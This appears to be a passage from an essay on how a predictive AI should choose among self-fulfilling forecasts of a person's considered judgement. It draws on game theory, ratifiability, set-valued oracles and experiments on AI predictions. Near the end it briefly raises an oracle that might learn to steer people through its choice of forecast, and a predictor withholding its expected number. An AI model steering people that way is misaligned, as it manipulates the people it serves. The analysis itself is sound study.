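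Still, a rule can avoid jumps only by ignoring the unannounced outcome. Maya's three fixed points have gaps between them, so any rule that gives different fixed points for different unannounced outcomes has to switch suddenly somewhere. Theories that select one equilibrium of a game also have jumps. Van Damme describes an analysis by Werner Güth and Reinhard Selten of bargaining over an artwork that may be a forgery, in which the predicted price jumps at certain values of the inputs, and reports that they could offer no plausible intuitive interpretation of the jumps.

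A simulation in *Which Echo Chamber?* shows that the starting point can decide the outcome. Dong and Ratliff model a company that learns from past applicants whom to hire next, with applicants from two equally productive groups. If one of the groups makes up less than 30% of the people hired, fewer of its members apply the next time, and if it makes up more, more of them apply, until they are half the pool. Dong and Ratliff ran the model twice from the same mix of applicants, once with an initial hiring rule that favored this group and once with a rule that did not. After 300 rounds, the hiring rule ignored group membership in both runs, but in the second run few members of the group were still applying. Someone who inspected only the final hiring rule would find it fair and might conclude that the group wasn't interested.

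The comparison is loose, because the simulated applicants stayed away in response to the company's earlier hiring, while Maya hears nothing during the corrections. But it is a reason not to treat the end point as a judgment on the merits, since whether Maya starts at 0.49 or 0.51 could depend on which leaflet she happened to pick up first. Similarly, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected at a stable point never give a reason to change the model that produced them, even if a better model exists.

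### The nearest stable point

A designer might combine the two rules and pick the stable point nearest the unannounced outcome. Heitzig rejects a version of this in a slightly different setting, where the oracle reports a range from the baseline to a fixed point and the designer must choose which fixed point to use. Not all of Heitzig's objections apply to an oracle that reports a single number.

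Heitzig objects that announcing the range up to the nearest stable point may push people toward the other stable point, which would make the range false. This objection doesn't apply to announcing a single fixed point. Heitzig also objects that the range may end at a point the corrections never reach, which is a problem for a single fixed point too. If the founder's baseline were 0.6, the nearest stable point would be 0.9, but the corrections would lead down to 0.1.

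The founder also illustrates a complaint about where the rule switches. It switches at 0.5, halfway between 0.1 and 0.9, but her reactions change direction at 0.8. The complaint doesn't apply to Maya, because the halfway point between 0.146 and 0.854 is also the border between the basins. Choosing the nearest stable point therefore gives the same answer for her as following the corrections, from every starting point except 0.5.

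Heitzig's remaining objection is that choosing the nearest stable point serves some outside goal, and so gives the oracle back the discretion that the proposal was supposed to remove. This seems too strong. An oracle that follows a rule set in advance has no discretion, whether the rule is to pick the nearest stable point or to follow the corrections. In both cases, the discretion belongs to whoever chose the rule.

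Heitzig prefers the corrections because someone who honestly starts from the baseline will not reach the equilibria in other basins. That is persuasive for a person who keeps asking the oracle and updating on each answer, but Maya hears only one announcement. If the predictor tells her 0.854 on the first day, her probability is 0.854, even though a series of corrections from 0.4 would have gone the other way.

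### How game theorists choose an equilibrium

Game theorists have the same problem whenever a game has several equilibria, because players would conform to any one of them if they expected it. In the stag hunt, two players each choose to be bold or cautious. If both are bold, each gets 4, and if both are cautious, each gets 2. If they differ, the cautious player gets 3 and the bold one gets nothing. "Both bold" and "both cautious" are self-consistent, but being bold has the higher expected payoff only if the probability that the other player will be bold is above two thirds.

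John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 general theory of equilibrium selection compares equilibria in two ways, as van Damme explains. Payoff dominance favors an equilibrium that all the players prefer, which here is "both bold". Risk dominance favors the equilibrium that is safer for players who are unsure which one to expect. In two-player games with two actions each, this is the equilibrium with the larger stability region, meaning the range of expectations under which conforming to it is best for both players. Here that is "both cautious", which is best under four ninths of all possible pairs of expectations, compared with one ninth for "both bold". Models of learning and evolution also favor the risk-dominant equilibrium, because a process with occasional random changes enters the larger basin of attraction more easily and is harder to dislodge from it.

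Risk dominance is thus closely related to the widest-basin rule, which gives a tie for Maya. Her reactions are symmetric, since g(1 − p) = 1 − g(p), so swapping "endorse" and "reject" would leave her reaction function unchanged. A rule that depends only on her reactions and treats the two verdicts alike must therefore give an answer that the swap also leaves unchanged, and the only such fixed point is 0.5. Harsanyi and Selten made a similar principle an axiom of risk dominance. If a game looks the same to both players but each prefers a different equilibrium, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

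Maya's tie is also fragile. If she gives the predictor 95% credence, the border between the basins rises to 0.536 and the lower basin becomes the wider one. It isn't obvious why width should matter, either. Comparing widths gives drafts near 0.9 as much weight as drafts near 0.4, although no competent predictor who knew her unannounced outcome would start from 0.9.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory includes a second device, the tracing procedure, which leads from the players' uncertain expectations to a single equilibrium. It starts with an artificial game in which each player responds only to a prior guess about the others. It then gradually increases the weight on what the others actually do and follows the equilibrium as it shifts. Maya's trust in the predictor can serve as that weight. With no trust, her only self-consistent outcome is 0.4. As trust increases, this outcome moves continuously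 through 0.379, 0.217 and 0.180 to 0.146, without meeting the other fixed points that appear along the way. The tracing procedure therefore reaches the same answer as the repeated corrections, which is some support for 0.146. But it is also just as sensitive to the starting point, and from 0.51 it would lead to 0.854.

In the stag hunt, payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but van Damme finds their arguments unconvincing. Harsanyi and Selten themselves accepted Robert Aumann's point that talking beforehand would not help the players, because each gains if the other hunts the stag and so would urge the other to do so whatever he planned to do himself. They concluded that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential must "explicitly incorporate it into one's concept of rationality".

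The 1988 theory didn't settle the matter, and Harsanyi later proposed another in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*. Even closely related principles can select different strategies. Van Damme compares risk dominance with a rule that he and Hans Carlsson derived by assuming that players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. In a group version of the stag hunt, a bold player gets 1 if everyone is bold and nothing otherwise, while a cautious player always gets x. With two players, both rules select boldness when x is below 0.5. With three players, risk dominance selects it when x is below about 0.38, but the other rule does so only when x is below one third. Real players don't reliably follow these theories. In the experiment in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, a single equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but only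 half the subjects chose the corresponding strategy.

Maya's case differs from the game in two ways. Playing the risk-dominant strategy protects a player against being let down by another player, but Maya has no partner. The closest thing she has is a predictor that might make a mistake. More importantly, the players' payoffs are fixed before anyone asks which equilibrium to expect, so everyone can agree that 4 is better than 2, whereas the prediction can change how much Maya values giving.

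### What Maya would want to be true of her

The remaining rule is to ask Maya herself which prediction she prefers. This seems closer to the spirit of reflective endorsement than measuring distances or basins, but it is hard to decide when to ask her. At the start of the year she may want to be the sort of person who gives, and so prefer 0.854. But she hasn't yet examined that wish, and we aim at reflective endorsement because unexamined wishes can be mistaken. At the end of the year, her answer may depend on what the predictor told her at the beginning. Suppose everyone prefers the prediction that favors the verdict they reached. Then about 854 of every thousand people like Maya will be glad they heard the prediction they were given, whether it was 0.854 or 0.146.

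The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for single decisions that has the same limitation. A choice passes, or is "ratifiable", if it still looks best to someone who expects to make it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives an example in which two choices pass. A "nice demon" predicts which of two acts a person will choose and places a reward on that act, worth 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Someone who expects to choose the first act expects the reward to be there, and so expects to get nothing by switching. The same is true of the second act. In another of Skyrms's examples, a "mean demon" punishes whichever act it predicted. No choice passes, because a person who expects to choose one act always has reason to switch. Maya's self-fulfilling and self-defeating patterns have the same structures as these two examples.

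Skyrms also proves a result that supports the second view. Suppose a person knows that she will learn something, or merely think some more, and then take the act that looks best. If she also knows which act she would take in each case, she can be certain in advance that her act will be ratifiable. Self-consistency is therefore more than a convenience for predictors, because a person with enough self-knowledge can already expect it of her own choices. But the result doesn't determine which ratifiable act she will choose, and it requires more self-knowledge than most people have, and more than anyone facing the mean demon could have.

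Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice must be ratifiable. Rabinowicz (2012) opposes this requirement in *Ratifiability and stability*, first published in 1988. For problems like the mean demon's, Skyrms suggests that a person who sees that no choice is ratifiable may as well take whatever looks best at present and accept that she will regret it. For people without any fixed point, a defender of the second view could similarly fall back on their unannounced outcome.

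The nice demon case has an obvious tie-breaker, since 2 is more than 1 whichever act the person expects to choose. Maya would need a standard that likewise stays the same whichever prediction she hears.

Hilary Greaves's "Leap" (2013) makes the need for a principle especially clear. Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and confidence helps him jump. His chance of making it equals his confidence that he will, so if he is 30% confident, his chance is 30%. His reaction function is therefore g(p) = p. Every degree of confidence is self-consistent, so requiring self-consistency rules out none of them. The nearest fixed point to his present confidence is that confidence itself, repeated corrections never move him, and there are no basins of attraction to compare.

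Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, use Leap to separate two ways of judging a belief. The first judges the state of having the belief by how well it fits the world as it is. Once Bob has a confidence of y, his chance is y, so he expects no other degree of confidence to be more accurate. This holds for every y. The second judges the act of forming the belief by what it brings about. If Bob adopts y, his expected squared error is y(1 − y), which is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and zero when y is 0 or 1, so he would be most accurate if he became certain either way. Konek and Levinstein argue that rational belief depends on the state rather than the act, because a belief is good when it fits the world, not when it changes the world to fit it. If they are right, accuracy gives Bob no reason to change his confidence, whatever it is.

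Bob does have another reason. He wants to get across, so he should hope to be certain of success. He wants to get across whether his confidence is 0.1 or 0.9, just as the founder wants her company to succeed whatever the oracle tells her. So asking Bob or the founder which outcome they most want gives a clear answer. Maya's case is different because the question is whether she should want to give the money away, and her answer may differ between the outcomes she is comparing.

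### Does any rule follow from reflective endorsement?

Asking Maya's later selves can sometimes settle the choice without an outside principle. A designer could describe the alternatives to people who heard each prediction and ask which they would rather have heard. Perhaps many of those who heard 0.854 would admit that they gave mainly because they had been predicted to, and would rather have heard 0.146, while those who heard 0.146 were content. Then 0.146 has the better claim, because people at both outcomes approve of it after reflection. This test seems to follow from the idea of reflective endorsement, but it may not settle the choice, because each group might prefer its own outcome.

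Any other way of breaking the tie has to use something besides Maya's reactions, which are symmetric and so can't favor 0.146 over 0.854. The repeated corrections and the tracing procedure reach 0.146 only because they start from 0.4, the number that the first view treats as the target, and their result depends only on which side of 50% that number is on. Among people who react as Maya does, someone with a 1% chance of endorsing the plan if left alone gets the same target as someone with a 49% chance, while someone with a 51% chance gets the opposite one. If the unannounced outcome matters enough to decide between the fixed points, a designer needs a reason not to use it directly. The best available reason is that Maya will find out, but that supports using any self-consistent target and doesn't favor this way of choosing one.

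The corrections would be better justified if they described how Maya actually thinks. People making up their minds often notice which way they are leaning, treat that as evidence about where they will end up, and lean a little further. If Maya spent her year this way, her own reflection would take her to 0.146 without any announcement. Her unannounced outcome would then be 0.146 instead of 0.4, so the first view would give the same answer.

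## Third view: the target is the whole set of self-consistent conclusions

On the third view, designers should stop looking for a rule that selects one of Maya's outcomes, because her values don't determine a single one. If she hears 0.146, the number is correct, and the people who hear it and reject the plan do so after a year of thinking. The same goes for 0.5 and 0.854. A designer who chooses 0.146 anyway adds something that Maya's values don't contain, and a system that acts on that number acts partly on the designer's preference among tie-breaking rules. If all three conclusions would stand, an accurate description of what she would endorse includes all three.

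Ideal-adviser theories lead to a similar position without any predictor. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, imagines Greenie, who wants health, interesting work and close relationships, and cares a great deal about the environment. A fully informed Greenie might do equally well as a conservationist in Rangat, a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a climate scientist in New York or a banker in Brussels who invests in green technology. She might also flourish as an eco-terrorist. Horne argues that Greenie's present outlook doesn't determine which of these better-informed selves should advise her. They disagree about how she should live, and she has no further standpoint from which to judge between them.

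Having no single answer is different from having one that nobody knows. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, illustrates the difference with a party at which you may have promised Mary your vote. In one version, you can't remember whether you promised. In the other, you remember every word, but you were fairly drunk and what you said was ambiguous, so the facts don't settle whether it was a promise. A recording would help only in the first version. The predictor is in a position like the second, since it already knows Maya's unannounced outcome and her whole reaction function. If it gave 0.146 and 0.854 equal odds and acted on the average, it would be treating one of them as the correct but unknown answer. Williams is more cautious than the third view needs to be. He counts "handle it like ordinary uncertainty" among the serious options and reports no consensus on how people should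 act in such cases.

### Two ways to act on a set

Supervaluation, a method philosophers use for vague words, suggests one way to use a set of conclusions. Under this method, a sentence with a vague word is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise. Ten thousand grains of sand in a pile are a heap wherever one sensibly draws the line, but whether forty grains are a heap depends on the line. *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles, 2007), a survey of what economists and philosophers do when comparisons fail, contrasts supervaluation with fuzzy set theory, which allows statements to be partly true.

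Applied to Maya, supervaluation means that the system acts only on what every self-consistent outcome supports. Suppose opening a free donor account is worthwhile if she has at least a 10% chance of endorsing the plan, and transferring the money is right only if she has at least a 90% chance. All three outcomes support opening the account and none supports the transfer, so the system opens the account and doesn't transfer the money. But if another step is worthwhile only when the chance is at least 60%, only the 0.854 outcome supports it, and supervaluation doesn't settle whether to take it.

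The other use is permissive, meaning that each member of the set is acceptable and the person may choose any of them. Horne comes close to this view. He holds that the actual person is completely free to choose which ideal self has authority. He recognizes that this is awkward, since theorists turned to idealized selves because actual selves make mistakes. On this view, Maya would look at the three outcomes and decide which to become.

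The permissive use is riskier if the system chooses which outcome to follow. Suppose a charitable trust costs $2,000 to set up in March, and the money moves in June. A system that may follow any outcome at any time could pay the fee based on the 0.854 outcome, which supports the plan, then cancel in June based on the 0.146 outcome, which does not. No outcome supports paying for a trust and then not using it. The obvious fix is to hold the system to its first choice, but that choice then becomes a rather arbitrary selection rule.

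Yudkowsky favors something closer to the first use. He has explained that "coherent" in coherent extrapolated volition means that an AI should act only on the parts of a person's extrapolated wishes that agree with one another, not that all of them will agree. Where there are several attractors, or end points that reflection might settle into, he wants the AI to "hold satisficing avenues open" rather than make the decision itself. Satisficing options are good enough, though perhaps not the best. For Maya, the system could put half her income in an account from which she can later give it away or spend it. This wouldn't be her first choice under any of the conclusions she might reach, but she could probably live with it under all of them.

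Yudkowsky's essay adds that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. He imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't now understand. He thinks this would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake. By the same reasoning, if a transfer is irreversible and Maya firmly opposes it in one outcome, her objection should weigh more than her approval in another.

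Keeping options open has a drawback, however. If the money was meant for famine relief this winter, holding it for a year is close to rejecting the plan.

### A set that stays true after she hears it

The numbers 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854 describe how Maya reacts to single forecasts. If the predictor tells her a range or a list, she reacts to that instead, and the resulting probability may fall outside it. Heitzig's paper on set-valued oracles avoids this by constructing a credal set, a set of probabilities that the oracle reports instead of a single one.

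Let f(C) be the probability that Maya endorses the plan after hearing the set C. Hearing a set with one member is the same as hearing a single forecast, so f({p}) = g(p). Hearing the empty set is the same as hearing nothing, so f(∅) = 0.4.

Requiring only that Maya's reaction to the set lie in the set, f(C) ∈ C, is too weak a test. The sets {0.146}, {0.5} and {0.854} all pass, and so does the whole range from 0 to 1, so the predictor has as much choice as before. A set can also pass if Maya considers all of it but fail if she notices only part. If she is told "0.45 to 0.65" and responds as she would to the middle, 0.55, her probability becomes 0.56, which is in the range. If she remembers mainly the lower end, her probability becomes 0.44, which is outside it.

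Heitzig therefore uses a stronger condition. A set is strongly self-consistent if it contains the reaction to every one of its subsets, including the empty one, and contains nothing else:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The set {0.146} now fails because it leaves out 0.4, her reaction to silence. The range from 0.45 to 0.65 fails because it leaves out both 0.4 and 0.44.

To find sets that pass, let F be the operator that collects the reactions to all subsets of a set, so that F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}. A strongly self-consistent set is then a fixed point of F. Unlike f, F preserves order whatever Maya is like. This means that adding members to C never removes any from F(C), because every subset of the smaller set is also a subset of the larger one.

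Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved that an order-preserving function on a complete lattice always has a least fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which any group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Sets of probabilities ordered by inclusion form a complete lattice, because the union of any group of sets is its least upper bound and the intersection is its greatest lower bound.

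In the proof, a set C is a trap if F(C) ⊆ C, meaning that announcements in C produce only reactions in C. The full range from 0 to 1 is a trap, so at least one exists. Let L be the intersection of all the traps.

1. L is inside every trap C, so F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since this holds for every trap, F(L) ⊆ L.
2. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is itself a trap.
3. L is inside every trap, so L ⊆ F(L). Together with step 1, this gives F(L) = L.

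Every other fixed point is also a trap, so it contains L.

This argument doesn't require continuity, as the 1954 proofs did, so it covers the cases that Barrow raised against Simon. If Maya does the opposite of whatever verdict she hears, neither "endorse" nor "reject" is self-consistent, but the set containing both is, because each is her reaction to the other. The obvious drawback is that "you will endorse it or reject it" predicts almost nothing.

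A predictor can compute the least fixed point by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first round gives {0.4}, and the second adds Maya's reaction to hearing 0.4. Because the number of subsets grows quickly, the first five rounds can have up to 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members. The rounds may also approach a number without reaching it, so Heitzig restricts the answers to closed sets, which contain their own limits. He shows that the process then converges on the least fixed point if f is continuous. If predictions have no effect on Maya, f is always 0.4 and the answer is {0.4}, an ordinary forecast.

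### What the oracle tells the founder

Heitzig tries this out on the startup founder, whose self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 and whose baseline is 0.4. She responds to the midpoint m of whatever she hears, but ambiguity unsettles her and pulls her chance of success back toward 0.4. If the answer has width w, her chance becomes

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

Hearing no prediction gives 0.40, and hearing 0.40 gives 0.31. Hearing 0.31 alone gives 0.23, while hearing both 0.31 and 0.40 gives 0.27. After three rounds, the set is {0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40}. Heitzig's computation ends with every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40.

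This minimal answer includes 0.1 but misses 0.8 and 0.9, because the process starts at 0.4, in the lower basin, and none of the founder's reactions takes her past the border at 0.8. She would never learn that a forecast of 0.9 would also have been correct.

Heitzig's even-handed answer corrects this by starting from a set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast, here 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Applying F to this set leads to the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains all four values. For the founder, that is the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. If the oracle announces this interval, her chance of success is about 0.41, almost the same as before she asked.

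### Ranges for Maya

A set with gaps and isolated points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also works out a version in which every answer must be an interval. This version becomes very simple if we assume that a person's reaction to a reported range falls within the range of their reactions to the individual values in it. For example, Maya's probability would be 0.183 if she heard "0.2" and 0.382 if she heard "0.4", so under this assumption it must end up between 0.183 and 0.382 if she hears "0.2 to 0.4".

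People could easily violate this. Maya might decide that a predictor that can't give a single number is useless, check the charities' records herself and end up at 0.6. The founder violates it when forecasts are near the top of the scale. A forecast of exactly 0.94 gives her a chance of about 0.928. A range from 0.94 to 1 sounds better but gives her only 0.922, because the vagueness bothers her.

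If the assumption holds, and g is continuous and never decreases, the minimal interval runs from the baseline to the stable point that repeated corrections reach when they start at the baseline. For Maya, it runs from 0.146 to 0.4. Announcing any number in this interval gives her a probability between 0.146 and 0.382, and silence gives 0.4, so her probability stays within the interval in every case. The even-handed interval has to contain all three of her fixed points, so it runs from 0.146 to 0.854.

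The two kinds of answer behave differently as Maya changes:

| Version of Maya | Minimal range | Even-handed range |
|---|---|---|
| 90% credence in the predictor | 0.217 to 0.4 | 0.217 to 0.4 |
| 95% credence | 0.180 to 0.4 | 0.180 to 0.784 |
| Full credence | 0.146 to 0.4 | 0.146 to 0.854 |
| Full credence, unannounced outcome 0.49 | 0.146 to 0.49 | 0.146 to 0.854 |
| Full credence, unannounced outcome 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.854 | 0.146 to 0.854 |
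| Contrarian, unannounced outcome 0.4 | 0.146 to 0.854 | 0.146 to 0.854 |

Reporting a set reduces the problem of sudden jumps but doesn't remove it. The minimal range is still sensitive to the starting point, as the second view was. Moving Maya's unannounced outcome from 0.49 to 0.51 replaces one range with another that doesn't overlap it. The even-handed range is unaffected by that change, but it jumps when new fixed points appear, which happens somewhere between 90% and 95% credence.

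Maya's minimal range runs from 0.146 to 0.4. The upper end is the first view's target, and the lower end is the second view's, reached by following the corrections. Suppose a system acts only on what the whole minimal range supports. When a step depends on her probability passing some threshold, the system will take it only if both targets support it. This seems a sensible policy for someone undecided between the two views.

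These ranges can include more than self-consistent conclusions. The contrarian Maya, who moves away from whatever she hears, has exactly one self-consistent probability, 0.5, yet both her ranges are wide. Strong self-consistency requires the range to include her reaction to silence, then her reaction to hearing that reaction predicted, and so on, and her reactions swing between the two ends. The range describes how far announcements can move her, which is useful to know before speaking to her. But it is too broad as an account of what she would endorse, because it includes many probabilities that no forecast would make her settle on. A defender of the third view might do better to keep the fixed points as the target and use Heitzig's range only for deciding what to say.

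### When the range is too wide to use

The practical objection to sets is that they may not guide any action. A range from 0.146 to 0.854 is compatible with almost any decision about Maya's money. Heitzig answers that the minimal set covers the whole scale only if every strongly self-consistent set does, so we still learn something true about the case. A wide range can also lead to a decision. Heitzig suggests a safety check could compare the upper end of a range for the probability of harm with a limit, then let the system act, make it abstain, or refer the matter to someone else.

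Acting only on what every outcome supports works best when abstaining is safe. In Maya's case, if the system does nothing, the money stays in her account, just as it would if she rejected the plan. The rule therefore favors "reject" whenever the outcomes disagree. If her employer already sent half her pay to charity by default, the same rule would favor "endorse". The set of outcomes doesn't determine which default is right, so someone has to defend the default separately.

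Every degree of confidence is self-consistent for Bob at his chasm, so the set is unhelpful in another way. If he is 30% confident, the minimal answer is 0.3 and the even-handed one is everything from 0 to 1. Neither includes the useful fact that he would certainly make it if a predictor he fully believed told him so. The argument for the third view fails here because Bob wanted to get across all along, so choosing certainty of success adds nothing to his values. The argument is good only when a person's own aims, held steady across the outcomes, don't rank those outcomes.

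### Announcing a range is still an announcement

Maya reacts to ranges as well as to numbers, so reporting a range can still change her probability. Suppose again that she responds to the middle of what she hears. The range that is minimal under Heitzig's rule, from 0.146 to 0.4, lowers her probability from 0.4 to about 0.246. The even-handed range raises it to 0.5, a smaller change, even though that range is wider. This can happen because the rule makes a range minimal only in what it contains and doesn't limit its effect on her.

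The construction guarantees only that her probability will end up inside the range and will stay there if she asks for something narrower. If the predictor tells her that it expects 0.246, her probability falls to 0.221, which is still inside. This is an advantage over a single forecast of 0.4, which her reaction falsifies at once. But a predictor that reports only the range while expecting 0.246 is withholding information. Its defenders can reply that to give her an exact number that stays correct, it would have to pick one of her fixed points, which the third view rules out.

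### Minimal or even-handed?

A critic can also say that this view only replaces one choice with others, since someone must decide between the minimal and the even-handed answer, and between allowing any set and allowing only intervals. Heitzig grants that the first choice is substantive, because the minimal answer includes no more than it must, while the even-handed one gives every equilibrium the same standing. Heitzig leaves open which is better.

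Heitzig's defense is that the oracle has nothing left to choose, because either rule gives one answer once the designers have fixed the kind of set. Neither rule favors high probabilities over low ones. Heitzig therefore offers the minimal set as a tie-breaker for the AI design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), which calls for selection criteria that people write down in advance and can audit. This is a good answer to the worry that an oracle might learn to steer people through its choice of fixed point, but it leaves the designers with the same discretion as before.

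The designers' choice of range can change what happens to Maya. Suppose a step is worthwhile only if she has at least a 60% chance of endorsing the plan. Every number in the minimal range is below 60%, so the step isn't worthwhile on that range. The even-handed range has numbers on both sides of 60%, so it leaves the question open. Heitzig defends leaving the other equilibria out of the interval version with the same argument used for following the corrections. That argument relies on the starting point to rule out 0.854. Anyone who adopted the third view because nothing in Maya's values rules out 0.854 should therefore prefer the even-handed range and accept that it will settle fewer questions.

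### Reactions that nobody has observed

All of this requires knowing how Maya would react to sets she never sees. In steps of one percentage point, there are 101 single forecasts, 5,151 intervals and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets, and each person hears only one of them. Heitzig lists how to estimate the other reactions as an open question, since outcomes reveal only the reaction to the report the oracle actually made.

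If the assumption about ranges holds, the predictor has far less work to do, because it needs only Maya's reactions to single numbers. Rounding the ends of the interval outward to whole percentage points then makes little difference, and her two ranges become 14% to 40% and 14% to 86%. But the assumption is about how people react to ranges, so the predictor can't check it with data on single numbers.

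Following the rule makes the evidence even scarcer, because a predictor that always reports the minimal range collects data only on how people respond to minimal ranges. It must extrapolate to estimate their responses to any other announcement. The natural remedy is to give some people a randomly chosen number or range and record what they conclude. But some of those announcements would turn out to be false, and the people who heard them would have spent a year reflecting under their influence.

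## Do predictions really move people's considered judgements?

Whether the three views disagree in practice depends on how strongly people react to predictions about themselves. If Maya barely reacted, her unannounced outcome would be nearly self-consistent, and designers could aim for it without choosing between the views. Several research groups have given people predictions or descriptions of themselves, often random ones, and recorded what they did next, mostly in tasks that took only minutes. People's choices often changed, but by much less than Maya's made-up reaction function assumes.

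### Predictions that people never see

A prediction can affect a person's choice even if they never learn what was predicted. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's problem played for real money. Each participant could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants didn't know the prediction, but they knew that their choice couldn't change what was in the boxes, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. Someone might still take only Box B because they treat their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted.

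In the first study, with 200 people, 41% gave up the sure dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided what went into Box B. In a second study, with 601 people, the figures were 42% to 45% for the AI and 15% for a random device. No AI system had predicted anything, and the researchers said nothing about its accuracy. Participants in the second study guessed that it would be right about 62% of the time.

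That guess is too low to justify giving up the dollar, even for someone who treats their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability q, taking only Box B brings 3q dollars on average and taking both brings 1 + 3(1 − q), so taking only Box B is better when q exceeds two thirds. People who took one box and people who took both also gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy. Many of them therefore seem to have been moved by something other than a calculation from that accuracy. This gives some support to the worry that hiding a prediction is not the same as never making one.

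The effect also appeared in imaginary situations. For example, participants decided whether to turn down a job interview after another company had predicted whether they would keep looking. When the story included no prediction, 10.6% chose the option that corresponds to taking only Box B, compared with 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when a human expert did.

In the last study, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. For half of them the supposed AI always predicted one box, and for the other half it always predicted both. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came from the group for whom it always predicted both boxes. These people found Box B empty every time, so they had an ordinary reason to start taking the sure dollar, whatever they thought about being predictable. Naito and Shirado call the rise a self-fulfilling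 prophecy, but the study is better evidence that a predictor's record can improve while the predictor stays the same. More surprisingly, about 31% of this group still took only Box B in the last round, after finding it empty in the previous four.

### Moving toward the prediction

Maya hears what the predictor expects of her, so experiments that give people a specific description of themselves are closer to her case. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave people random statements about their moral values and said that an AI model had produced them. Participants then chose which of two imaginary patients should get a donor kidney. One patient always had longer to live, and the other had more children to support. The table gives the average share of choices that favored the patient with longer to live.

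| What participants heard about themselves | Study 2, from an AI | Study 3, from an AI | Study 3, from "expert psychologists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 40% | 40% |
| They care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% | 60% |
| They care more about dependents | 40% | 42% | 42% |

Study 2 had 322 participants and Study 3 had 369. Only the 60% figure differs clearly from that of the group that heard nothing. The 56% figure is borderline (p = 0.056), and in Study 3 the same kind of AI assessment produced a smaller difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling people that they cared about dependents had no detectable effect in either study.

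Study 2 comes close to showing two opposite predictions that both come true. People told that they cared more about life expectancy chose the patient with longer to live 56% of the time, and people told the opposite chose the patient with more dependents 60% of the time. On average, each random statement was right about the people who heard it. However, people told nothing also chose the patient with more dependents 55% of the time, so the second statement would have been right anyway.

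An earlier study by Chan and colleagues found no effect. In it, 91 people made ten kidney choices, heard an assessment and then made the same choices again. They may already have settled on a rule, which would suggest that a forecast matters less once someone has started thinking. But the comparison with Study 2 can't show that the ten earlier choices reduced the effect, because Study 2 changed the timing and also used statements that compared the two values directly and patients who differed in more ways.

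Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, report stronger evidence that people move toward a mistaken assessment. Their participants played investment games in which an algorithm assessed how likely the person receiving an investment was to repay it (Bauer 2022, *Mirror Mirror on the Wall (Additional data collection)*). People who saw an erroneous score of themselves behaved more as it predicted. Bauer and Gill think the score acted partly as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little, and partly as an excuse for selfishness. Someone who hears that she is unlikely to repay may feel that nobody expects her to. Neither explanation involves thinking harder about what is right, so this kind of movement is a poor model for the Maya who takes a forecast as evidence about the arguments.

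Anchoring also affects matters of taste. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, starts from earlier findings that seeing a system's prediction of your rating can distort the rating you give, even after you have tried the thing yourself. In an experiment described in Emory Business's *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*, participants heard that a system predicted they would love or hate a joke, and then rated it. Distorted ratings are a problem for both the user and the system, which bases its next predictions on them.

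### Moving away, or just moving

People who hear a prediction about themselves sometimes do the opposite. One cause is what psychologists call reactance, the discomfort people feel when their freedom seems threatened, which pushes them to reassert it. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, describe a 1975 experiment by Hannah and others in which people chose between pairs of card designs. The experimenters then told them that a personality test had predicted their next choices. People who were told that the test was moderately or highly accurate went against its predictions more often than those who were told it was inaccurate. This looks like Maya's self-defeating pattern, but picking the other card had no downside.

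Gorny and colleagues studied a choice that cost participants money. They gave each of 754 people 200 points, worth £2, and asked how many they would send to a stranger. An AI trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used details such as a person's age, education and income to predict whether they would send up to 50 points, 51 to 100, or more. People who saw the AI's prediction sent 31.5% of their points on average, compared with 35.8% among those who saw no prediction.

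Participants who saw a prediction were not significantly more likely to end up outside the predicted range, though. Someone who would have sent 72 points and instead sends 63 has given less, but a forecast of 51 to 100 is right either way. Such a forecast is neither self-fulfilling nor self-defeating. The announcement changed what people did, but a designer who checked only whether the forecasts were correct would have missed the change. Because the predictions were real, the experiment randomized only whether a participant saw one, not which range it gave. It therefore can't show how the same people would have reacted to a different forecast.

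Reactance may explain part of the result. Among participants who scored above the median on a reactance questionnaire, those who saw a prediction gave amounts about 3.6 percentage points further below the predicted range. But Gorny and colleagues examined this group after their main test had detected no movement out of the range, so this result is tentative and needs further testing.

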